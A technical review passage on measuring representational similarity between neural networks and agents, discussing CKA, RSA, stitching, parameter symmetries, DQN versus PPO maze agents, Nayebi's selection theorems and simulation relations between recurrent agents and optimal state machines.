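The two RSA results come from the same data. In the original set, opposite vectors are 2 apart and all other pairs are 1.41 apart. After the stretch, one opposite pair is 20 apart, the other is still 2 apart, and the remaining pairs are about 10 apart. The rank correlation between the Euclidean distances before and after the stretch is zero. The cosine distances don't change, because they depend only on angles, and stretching along an axis doesn't change the angles between vectors that lie on the axes.

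A CKA of 0.71 also doesn't mean the networks are 71% alike. Stretching the vectors a thousandfold would lower the CKA only to 0.707, the limit for this example. The next layer of a network can undo any such stretch, so the geometry can change without changing what the network does.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes match, after the best overall scaling, and a high ridge regression score. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. A high regression score doesn't guarantee a high CKA, as the stretched vectors show.

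### Representational similarity as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega connect what two networks encode with what anyone could do with it. Let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ be the activity of two networks, *X* their input and *Y* the correct answer to some task. *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) stands for the information that *A* and *B* share beyond what *C* already gives. The two networks are *functionally similar* for the task if neither adds anything about the answer to what the other holds:

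*I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *Y* | *Z*₂) = 0

They are *representationally similar* if the same is true of the input:

*I*(*Z*₂; *X* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *X* | *Z*₂) = 0

Representational similarity is therefore functional similarity for one particular task, reconstructing the input. This is the most detailed task possible, because the input determines the answer to every task in which *Y* is a fixed function of *X*. Two networks that encode the same information about the input must therefore encode the same information about all those answers. But networks that encode the same information about one task's answer can still differ in what they encode about the input, because they may discard different parts of what the task doesn't require.

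In the coin example, Agent A (which stores the counts) and Agent B (which stores the whole sequence) are functionally similar on the task of counting heads, but not representationally similar. After HTH, Agent A's state (2, 3) is compatible with three sequences, HHT, HTH and THH, while Agent B's state is compatible only with HTH. Agent B therefore has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, more bits of information about the input.

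The implication depends on unusual definitions of both terms. "Representationally similar" here means encoding the same information, not having the same geometry. An agent that stored the tosses in a scrambled code would count as representationally similar to Agent B, even if every geometry score for the pair were low. "Functionally similar" means that an ideal reader could work out the same things from both agents' activity, whatever the agents choose. An agent that stores the two counts and always answers 1/2 is functionally similar to Agent A. The implication therefore doesn't show that agents with matching representations behave alike.

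Ideal readers don't exist, so Almudévar and Ortega prove a second version for a limited family *V* of maps and probes. If a map in the family turns *Z*₁ into *Z*₂ without loss, then applying the map and then a probe reads from *Z*₁ anything the probe can read from *Z*₂. This works only if the combination also belongs to the family. Linear maps meet this condition because one followed by another is still linear, but networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons don't, because joining two of them makes a deeper network.

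To get a score, they assume that each network always responds to the same input with the same activity. They then measure how much of the variance in one network's activity the best map in the family can predict from the other's, in both directions, and take the lower value. This is linear predictivity if the family is all linear maps, and a form of Procrustes matching if it is only rotations and reflections. Enlarging the family can never lower the score, so two networks can look different when only rotations and reflections are allowed but identical when any linear map is.

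They tested the account on 58 trained image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. To measure functional similarity, they used stitching, which feeds a first network's activity through a small trained map into the remaining layers of a second. If the stitched network keeps nearly all of the second network's accuracy, the first network's activity contains the information the second needs to classify images. As the representational score approached 1, the share of pairs that kept over 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low scores also kept over 95% of the accuracy, which is consistent with the theory.

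The connection to the standard geometry scores is looser because it is an observed correlation, not a theorem. In simple fully connected networks, a score based on rotation and rescaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA. Almudévar and Ortega call the standard scores proxies. They compared only networks of the same broad type, none of them transformers or agents that act over many steps.

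### Variables that a high score can miss

Matching representations guarantee matching function only when the match is perfect. A score of 0.99 can hide the loss of a whole variable, because these scores give more weight to directions in which activity varies a lot. For example, if a third network responds to the same inputs with (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), linear CKA between its vectors and the stretched vectors is 0.99995, and linear predictivity is 1 in one direction and 0.99 in the other. Yet the third network responds identically to the last two inputs, so no probe of any size can tell them apart. If one of those inputs calls for turning left and the other for turning right, the missing 1% contains the information needed to choose between them.

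A probe for that variable would detect the loss, but only if someone thought to train one. Probes and geometry scores are therefore complementary, since each can detect differences that the other misses.

The weighting also affects comparisons on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) describes CKA as favouring alignment along the main axes of activity. CKA and RSA correlated at 0.91 across human brain regions, but one higher visual area matched artificial networks better under CKA than under RSA, relative to early visual cortex.

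### The choice of inputs and layers

A geometry score can also depend more on which inputs are compared than on which formula is used. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, demonstrate this with vowels, whose geometry is known. Two resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel at a point on a plane, and standard signal processing can measure them without any of the networks under test. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to score how well 27 representations of speech reproduce the distances between vowels in 15 languages.

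The median score was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models and 0.50 for untrained networks with the same architectures. Spectral features, which involve no learning, reached 0.85. Most of the 0.90 can therefore be obtained without training, so reporting that score alone would be misleading.

The advantage of trained models over spectral features also depended on the choice of vowels. In English, two random selections of five vowel categories would give advantages that differ by 0.146 on average, when the advantage itself is only 0.0545. The number of categories picked had no measurable effect. Merging 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest, which narrowed the gap between them. The counterpart for maze agents would be to average the activity over each room instead of comparing single squares,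 which could hide differences in how precisely two agents track their position.

Choosing the layer can also bias the result. If the researcher reports only the best layer, a deep network gets many chances to score well by luck, while a simple baseline with one layer gets only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounted for 46% of the reported margin in their data. They repeated the test on computer-generated images, where the correct geometry is known exactly. When they compared layers at matched depths instead of picking the best, raw pixels scored higher than all three trained vision models.

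These numbers come from speech and image models, and the effects may differ in size for agents. The cause applies to agents too, however, because every geometry score is computed on a chosen set of inputs. Repeating a comparison with several sets of states shows how much the choice affects the score.

### Benchmarks of the scores

Different scores can also rank the same networks differently. Across all 27 speech representations, Khaous and Wisniewski found that the rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 or more. Much of this agreement came from easy contrasts, such as between trained and untrained networks. Without the untrained networks and an image model, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone RSA and Procrustes correlated at 0.64.

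To decide which score is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Measuring the Measures* that image models from the same family, with the same kind of architecture and training, should look more alike than models from different families. They compared 35 models and computed d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, reached 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear predictivity 2.02. In a longer study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) also tested linear CKA, which reached 3.91.

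This result favours strict scores, because a flexible map can hide the differences between families. But if two architectures arrive at the same representation, a score that separates them is measuring some other difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may converge. Their ranking is more useful for telling families apart than for judging whether two agents of different designs encode the same information.

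In the broadest benchmark, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity scores against several kinds of known answer, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. In one of the six tests, they trained ten networks that differed only in their seed and checked whether pairs with less similar activity also gave less similar outputs, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In another, they added features to the training data that revealed the correct label with varying reliability, and checked whether the scores could separate networks that had learned to rely on this shortcut from those that hadn't.

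The table shows some of the results for one network in each domain. The numbers for output differences are rank correlations. For shortcuts, a value of 1 means perfect separation.

| Score | Output differences: graphs, language, images | Shortcuts: graphs, language, images |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.63, 0.44, 0.12 | 1.00, 0.47, 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 | 1.00, 0.43, 1.00 |
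| Linear predictivity | 0.48, 0.02, 0.21 | 0.61, 0.46, 0.99 |

For networks that differ only in their seed, similar activity predicted similar outputs moderately well at best. Most scores did well on the shortcut test with graphs and images, but none of the four did well with language.

No score was best for every type of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best score for images was Jaccard similarity, a rarely used measure of how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests newer scores on the same benchmark, also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

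Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale both matrices to the same norm. On the graph network, the version with scaling had a correlation of 0.63 with output differences, and the version without it had −0.18. Their benchmark covers only the last hidden layer of classifiers, so it can't show which version would suit the hidden states of a recurrent agent.

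## When the same choices rest on different representations

Agents that make the same choices can have different internal activity, which makes scores for geometry harder to interpret. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the activity can vary in one simple kind of network while the output stays the same.

The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so it turns an input *x* into hidden activity *W*₁*x* and then into an output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. It is simple enough to solve completely, though it isn't an agent in the full sense because it carries nothing over from one step to the next.

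### Absorbing a stretch into the readout

Take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁, and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The output stays the same, because the two changes cancel:

(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The hidden activity does change, from *W*₁*x* to *QW*₁*x*. The tenfold stretch of four activity vectors, which lowered several similarity scores, is a change of this kind. Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs copies its input, and both weight matrices are the identity. The hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are then the same as the inputs. If *Q* multiplies the first neuron's activity by ten, the input (1, 0) produces the hidden vector (10, 0), and the readout weight from that neuron falls from 1 to 0.1. The first output is still 0.1 × 10 = 1.

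The two networks give the same output for every possible input, even though the stretch lowers their RSA score, computed with Euclidean distances, to 0. Someone who relied on that score alone would conclude that the networks have nothing in common.

### Four classes of solution

Multiplying by *Q* doesn't produce every network that solves a task, because it can't change the number of independent directions in the activity. To find the rest, Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the training data but don't matter, and directions that never vary in the training data. The first layer can pass on the irrelevant directions as long as the readout ignores or cancels them. It can do anything with the unobserved directions, because the effect never appears on training inputs.

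They then sort all the networks with the lowest possible training error into four overlapping classes, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, *X* is the matrix of training inputs, with one column per input. The similarity matrix contains the inner product of the hidden vectors for each pair of training inputs.

| Class | What the weights also minimise | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
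|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖², the size of the overall map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², the hidden activity plus the readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², all the weights | Yes |

All least-squares solutions compute the same function, even on unobserved inputs, but their hidden geometry is almost arbitrary. In both minimum-norm classes, the hidden activity is fixed up to a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the similarity matrix. The copying network belongs to the minimum weight-norm class because its squared weights add up to 4, the lowest possible total. The stretch raises that total to 102.01, whereas rotating the hidden activity would have kept it at 4.

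Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-specific* if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and *task-agnostic* if the matrix depends on which weights the network happens to have. They illustrate the difference with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). In one general solution they found, the activity of 16 neurons for the 16 items forms an elephant when displayed as an image, and the similarity matrix doesn't reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activity. The minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with similarities between the inputs, so even two task-specific networks can have different geometries. These two minimum-norm solutions coincide if the inputs are whitened, that is, if their dimensions are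 uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Comparing networks as they drift

To see how these classes affect standard comparisons, Braun and colleagues moved each network at random within its class through the solutions of a small regression task for 100 steps. Along the way, they compared the hidden activity of pairs of networks, including pairs that computed different functions as well as pairs that computed the same one.

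Linear predictivity was only slightly higher, on average, between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. It depended more on whether the network used for prediction was task-agnostic or task-specific. Task-agnostic networks also encode irrelevant parts of the input, which gives a regression more information to use, so they predicted other networks well even when the functions differed. Among networks with the same function, scores were lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one, because no linear map can restore directions that the task-specific network has dropped.

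RSA was no more reliable. Whenever a pair included a task-agnostic network, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific networks, but it was not perfect between a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network with the same function. Braun and colleagues present these simulations as illustrations, and the exact scores depend on the task and settings.

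The drift soon caused large errors in a linear decoder that Braun and colleagues had fitted to the network's activity at the start of a walk, although the network's performance on the task never changed. For the same reason, a probe trained on one checkpoint of an agent could fail on a later one, so a researcher should retrain the probe before concluding that the agent has lost the information.

### What changes in nonlinear networks

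Practical networks have a nonlinearity between layers, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify images of handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. None of the network's labels for the training images changed.

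This behavioural match is loose because only the most likely label had to stay the same, and only on the training set. The probabilities and the answers to new images could have changed. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried alterations that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling neurons or adding neurons that the readout ignores. These alterations were enough to replace the task-specific similarity matrix with a task-agnostic one.

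Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, developed a general theory of such alterations for networks with one hidden layer. They studied parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input. A linear network can mix its neurons in any invertible way, but a nonlinearity rules out most mixing because it acts on each neuron separately. Theiss and colleagues prove that all the symmetries they catalogue change the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling a neuron's pattern of activity, or by reversing these operations. The geometry is therefore more constrained than in a linear network. In a ReLU network, for example, each line or plane along which the output bends needs at least one neuron, however the rest of the network changes.

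The remaining freedom can still be enough to reverse a similarity score. Consider the XOR task, where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Writing [*z*]₊ for the output of a ReLU neuron, two small networks solve it:

Difference network: [*x*₁ − *x*₂]₊ + [*x*₂ − *x*₁]₊

Sum network: [*x*₁ + *x*₂]₊ − 2[*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1]₊

| Input | Answer | Activity of the difference network | Activity of the sum network | Difference network with an idle neuron |
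|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 10) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0, 20) |

Both networks answer all four inputs correctly, but RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation gives −0.87. They also encode different information. The sum network has identical activity for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no probe could recover which input was 1. The difference network has identical activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

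The last column adds an idle neuron to the difference network. Its activity is 10[*x*₁ + *x*₂]₊ and its readout weight is zero, so it can't affect the output. But RSA with the sum network rises from −0.87 to +0.87, because the idle neuron copies a pattern from the sum network and its activity is large enough to dominate the distances. The two networks still compute different functions, since at (0.5, 0.5) the difference network outputs 0 and the sum network outputs 1.

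Ordinary training on XOR can also produce different geometries. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. Networks from different families had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. By adding and rescaling neurons, they also built pairs of networks that computed the same function but had nearly uncorrelated matrices, and pairs that computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices.

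Wider networks have more room for such changes. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible similarity scores to a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none can be written as a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to 1, those limits are −1 and 1. With 100 such inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough to reach the full range. The proof doesn't establish how often training produces extreme scores.

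Real agents seldom compute exactly the same function, but agents that behave almost alike can also have different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar representations, for a family of models that includes common kinds of language model.

### Similar activity, different predictions

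Trained networks can also behave differently despite having similar representations, and this has been known for longer. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained small transformers of different sizes, from different starting weights, on an artificial hierarchical language. They tested the models throughout training and on several kinds of new material that required systematic generalisation. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which representation they compared.

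Agents with similar representations may still choose differently, because later layers may use the same activity differently or because a high similarity score may hide a small difference on which the choice depends. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024) tested the link between representation and function by ablation, or disabling part of a network. Every similarity measure tested was more sensitive to changes in what a linear decoder could read than to changes in the network's performance. A similarity score therefore measures the information available in a representation better than the information the network uses.

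### Two learning objectives in the same maze

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) provide the clearest evidence from agents. They trained two networks to find a goal in a simulated labyrinth, seen from above, with six left-or-right decisions on the way. The networks had the same architecture up to their output layers. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.

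Halvagal and colleagues then compared the networks' activity for two kinds of state pairs. In the first kind, the same action is best in both states. In the second, the states are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, so relabelling the actions turns one state's possible futures into the other's. For example, if the goal is at the top right of a 2 × 2 grid, the top-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent, because moving right from the top-left square corresponds to moving up from the bottom-right one. Both squares are one step from the goal, but their best actions differ.

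In the DQN network, activity was similar for equivalent states but not for states with the same best action. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Overlap between the two kinds of state pairs can't explain PPO's result, because in the labyrinth 30% of all pairs shared a best action and only 5% of those were also equivalent.

DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from, with DQN using stored past experience and PPO using experience from its current policy. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. In a smaller labyrinth, Deep SARSA's activity followed the DQN pattern, which suggests that the objective is the main cause. The evidence is weaker outside the labyrinth. In a pole-balancing task, each agent had similar activity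 across states in which it chose the same action, and only DQN had raised similarity between mirror-image states. In the video game Pong, DQN's similarity between mirror images was only slightly above the baseline.

The researchers matched the agents on success but not on individual choices. Both networks solved the labyrinth, and Halvagal and colleagues show that both had learned optimal actions. If each square has only one shortest route to the goal, two optimal agents must choose the same actions. But the study doesn't report how often the agents agreed or compare their action probabilities. It therefore shows that agents with different representations can be equally successful, and they probably made the same choices too. The main comparison also uses only one network of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the patterns vary with the random seed.

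Such differences may matter when agents learn something new. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then moved them to another. Pretraining on Space Invaders raised DQN's score in Breakout from 4.15 to 5.45, while PPO's barely changed, from 5.13 to 5.06. When DQN moved from Space Invaders to Pong, however, its score halved, from 11.78 to 5.89. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that symmetries in the representation help when the new game shares them, but they describe the evidence as correlational. To test whether the symmetries are the cause, they propose training PPO to encode the same ones as DQN and checking whether its transfer improves.

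### Why noise and small weights favour similar geometries

Separately trained networks often resemble one another, even though many representations can support the same choices. Braun and colleagues suggest that noise in the weights is one reason. In the stretched copying network, the first hidden neuron has an activity of 10 and a readout weight of 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in that weight changes the output by 1. In the original network, where the activity is 1, the same error changes the output by only 0.1. Shrinking the activity instead would require larger readout weights, which would amplify errors in the first layer.

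For a two-layer linear network, Braun and colleagues prove that the expected error under noise in the weights grows with ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this quantity. Among networks that solve the task, those most robust to this noise are therefore all task-specific and have the same similarity matrix.

Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, because the extra error it causes depends only on the overall map *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same before and after the stretch. Robustness to input noise selects the least-squares solutions, which include networks with almost any geometry. Accuracy on new data doesn't constrain the geometry either, since it also depends only on the overall map. So two linear agents could match on the training set, on new data and under noisy observations, and still have unrelated similarity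 matrices.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, starting from eight different sets of weights. Rescaling neurons, adding idle ones or duplicating existing ones didn't change the output, but it made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights. Duplication increased this sensitivity the least, because independent errors in the copies partly average out.

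Small weights have a similar effect. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the ReLU networks that compute the same function with the smallest total squared weights have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width. Minimising the weights removes idle neurons, which add to the total without contributing to the output. Each remaining pattern counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. All six of their XOR solutions meet the conditions. However, the result applies only to networks that compute the same function. The difference and sum networks solve the same task but compute different functions, so minimising their weights separately wouldn't have to make them alike.

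Whether these results explain real similarities depends on training. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find economical solutions even without a penalty. But Braun and colleagues call the preference for robust weights an inductive bias, not a general principle. Their theorems also describe the best solutions without showing that training reaches them.

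Another explanation, the contravariance principle, is that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks that master hard tasks must converge. Theiss and colleagues object that harder tasks usually involve larger networks, and extra width adds ways to implement the same function, so the range of solutions need not shrink as tasks get harder. Their objection applies to the principle on its own, and networks may still converge when training also favours small weights.

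### What capable agents must remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a separate argument for convergence, based on competence. It proves selection theorems, which derive what an agent must have inside it from how well it performs. The agent bets on whether an event will occur if certain actions follow. Its regret on a bet is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate.

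Suppose two corridors in a maze look identical, and the agent can distinguish them only by remembering how it got there. Turning left leads to food with probability 0.9 in one corridor and 0.1 in the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets that left leads to food, its regret is 0 in the first corridor. In the second, it wins 10% of the time when it could have won 90%, so its regret is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. The average is 0.44, the same as for betting at random.

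Nayebi's theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose the margins are as wide as in the example, and a fraction *a* of the evaluation consists of decisive bets on histories that the agent's memory has merged. Then average regret is at least 0.44*a*. If an agent's average regret is 0.01, such bets can therefore make up at most about 2% of its evaluation. The theorem also covers agents that randomise their choices and agents that are only good on average.

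This establishes that capable agents share whatever information they need to win the decisive bets. To show that their whole memories match, Nayebi must also assume minimality, which means that an agent's memory is the same after any two histories that call for the same confident bets. If two agents are minimal and their regret approaches zero on the same bets, each agent's memory determines the other's. Nayebi's blog post about the paper (2026) states this result without the minimality condition, which makes convergence sound more certain than the theorem does.

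An agent can have low regret without being minimal. Suppose the only bet is whether the next coin toss will be heads, and a probability of at least 0.6 counts as confident. The probability is 3/5 after HTH and 4/5 after HHH, so a minimal agent would have the same memory after both sequences. Agents A and B both bet perfectly, but A stores different counts after the two sequences and B stores the sequences themselves, so neither agent is minimal. The task-agnostic networks of Braun and colleagues likewise keep information that the task doesn't need.

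Even with minimality, the theorem constrains the information in the two memories but not their geometry. It guarantees only that some invertible recoding turns one memory into the other. That recoding can be any one-to-one relabelling of the states, including the tenfold stretch or a scrambled code. Linear predictivity is stricter, allowing only invertible linear maps. Two agents could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and have an RSA score of zero.

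The theorems guarantee more information about an agent's probabilities when the bets are more detailed. An agent that puts the probability of an event at 0.7 and one that puts it at 0.9 will both bet on it. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same best bet on every such test even though the underlying probabilities differ, so perfect betting can't reveal which probabilities an agent has stored. Researchers can recover these probabilities more precisely by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and lotteries with known odds, then seeing where it switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. With a single 50-50 lottery, the bound is 0.5, which is no better than always guessing 1/2.

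The difference between DQN and PPO in the labyrinth is compatible with Nayebi's theorems because Halvagal and colleagues compared the geometry of the representations, using the angles between activity vectors. The two agents may still hold the same information about the maze, although PPO's estimates of future reward were less accurate than DQN's, which hints that they don't. Training probes to read the distance to the goal from both networks would test this more directly.

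## Comparing agents by how their internal state changes

Geometry scores such as CKA and RSA treat each time step as a separate data point, so they would stay the same if the time steps of both agents were shuffled in the same way. But an agent that acts over many steps does much of its computing in the update from one hidden state to the next. Researchers can therefore also compare two agents by the rules that govern these updates.

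### Recurrent agents as state machines

A recurrent network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state is a state machine in which the rule *g* gives the next state and the rule *f* gives the output. Its states are vectors instead of entries in a short list, but the definitions for simple machines still apply.

Mikulik and colleagues compare agents with a relation from computer science called simulation. Machine *M* simulates machine *N* if some map φ turns each state that *N* can reach into a state of *M*, matches the two starting states, and satisfies two conditions for every input *x* and state *s*:

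φ(*g*_N(*x*, *s*)) = *g*_M(*x*, φ(*s*))  and  *f*_N(*x*, *s*) = *f*_M(*x*, φ(*s*))

The first condition is that the map preserves transitions, meaning that updating *N* and then applying the map gives the same state as applying the map and then updating *M*. The second is that the map preserves outputs.

For example, consider two machines that show whether someone has pressed a button an odd or even number of times. One has two states, "even" and "odd". The other cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Mapping 0 and 2 to "even" and 1 and 3 to "odd" meets both conditions, so the two-state machine simulates the four-state machine. No map works in the other direction, because it would have to send "even" to both 0, where the four-state machine starts, and 2, where it is after two presses. The less detailed machine therefore simulates the more detailed one, though the word "simulates" might suggest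 the opposite. In the same way, the coin agent that stores counts simulates the agent that stores whole sequences, but not the reverse.

Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other. The button machines show that this is stricter than giving the same outputs. Simulation in one direction can be much less informative. A machine is minimal if it merges into one state all histories that never require different outputs, now or later. A minimal machine simulates every machine that behaves exactly as it does, because two histories that leave the other machine in the same state must lead to the same future outputs, so the minimal machine has merged them too. Only simulation in the opposite direction tests anything beyond behaviour, namely whether the other machine has merged the same histories.

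Even when two machines can each simulate the other, the comparison covers only the states they reach in normal operation. The coin agent with an idle second copy of its counts is computationally equivalent to the agent with one copy, although the two can respond differently to interventions.

### Trained networks and optimal agents

Mikulik and colleagues applied simulation to small agents whose best strategy they could calculate. In ten of their 14 tasks, the agent predicted the next observation in a random sequence, such as tosses of a biased coin or draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payoffs, trying to earn as much as possible. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the bias, mean or payoffs changed between episodes. Because the agent's weights were fixed after training,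 it had to learn these values during each episode using its hidden state.

The trained agents were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep and discard. Their states contained 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues compared them with Bayes-optimal agents, which start with the correct probabilities for the unknown quantities and update them exactly. The optimal agents need to store only a few numbers. In a bandit that pays 1 or 0, for example, the optimal agent counts each lever's wins and losses.

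For prediction tasks, the researchers gave each of a task's ten networks the same observations as the optimal agent, summed the KL divergence between the network's and the agent's predictions over each episode, and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For bandit tasks, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be optimal. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. In the plotted examples, this held even in episodes of 30 steps, ten more than in training.

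To compare the internal states, they gave both agents the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, these were the trained network's own actions and rewards. They reduced the trained network's state to its main directions of variation, keeping two to four to match the number of values in the optimal agent's state. These directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks. They then trained a second, small neural network to learn the map φ from 500 episodes and tested it on 500 others.

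They calculated two scores. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the receiving agent's actual states. Output dissimilarity measures how much the output that the receiving agent computes from a mapped state differs from the output of the agent that the state came from.

When φ mapped the trained network's states to states of the optimal agent, state dissimilarity and output dissimilarity were both low, so the optimal agent simulated the network well. When the mapping went the other way, state dissimilarity was still low in almost all tasks, but output dissimilarity was often substantial, so the network didn't always simulate the optimal agent accurately.

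Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks keep distinctions they don't need, such as the order of the tosses in heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Training doesn't reward a network for merging the states it reaches after these two sequences. The optimal agent is in the same state after both, and no map can send that single state to two different states of the network.

The procedure itself is a second possible explanation. When the researchers put a mapped state into the network, they used φ to set its values along the main directions and fixed the others at their averages. This discarded between 3% and 12% of the variance. If the network relied on some of the discarded activity, its output would change even if it had merged all the right histories. Measuring the distance between the network's states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads would help distinguish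 the two explanations.

The successful direction is also weaker evidence of shared computation than it seems. The networks already behaved almost optimally, and a minimal machine simulates any machine that behaves as it does. If φ recovers the optimal agent's state accurately, the resulting output is what the optimal agent would have predicted. Output dissimilarity in this direction is then close to a second measurement of behaviour.

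The map φ can easily recover the optimal state even from an untrained network. On the bandits, state dissimilarity was low before training, and training often made no significant difference. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large network with random weights tends to follow a different path for each sequence of inputs, so its state preserves the whole history and φ can compute the counts from it.

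The researchers also tracked behaviour during training by measuring the distances between all ten networks and the optimal agent at regular intervals. They plotted the results using multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat plot so that the distances between them are preserved as well as possible. The networks differed somewhat early on, then converged on the optimal agent in similar ways. They mastered different parts of the episode at different stages of training. Because the plots use only behaviour, they don't show whether the internal states also converged.

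### Approximate maps between machines

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether agents that behave nearly alike must also have nearly the same internal structure.

A transducer is a state machine that can behave randomly. In state *s*, given action *a*, it produces output *o* and moves to state *s*′ with probability κ(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *a*). Cifuentes uses transducers to represent an agent's model of its environment, with actions as inputs and observations as outputs. A transducer's behaviour, which he calls its interface, is the probability of each sequence of outputs given the actions.

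A homomorphism is a map between the states of two transducers that preserves the probabilities at each step. If several states of the first transducer map to state *t* of the second, the probability that the second produces output *o* and moves to *t* must equal the total probability that the first produces *o* and moves to one of those states. In the map from the four-state button machine to the two-state one, for example, every probability is 0 or 1.

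An approximate homomorphism allows these probabilities to be slightly wrong. Cifuentes proves that an error of size ε in the map changes the behaviour by at most a constant multiple of ε, as long as later differences count for less. Approximate maps can also be chained from one transducer to a second and then a third.

Whether similar behaviour implies similar structure depends on the type of transducer. It doesn't for unrestricted transducers, because some simple interfaces have several implementations with no homomorphism between them, not even an approximate one.

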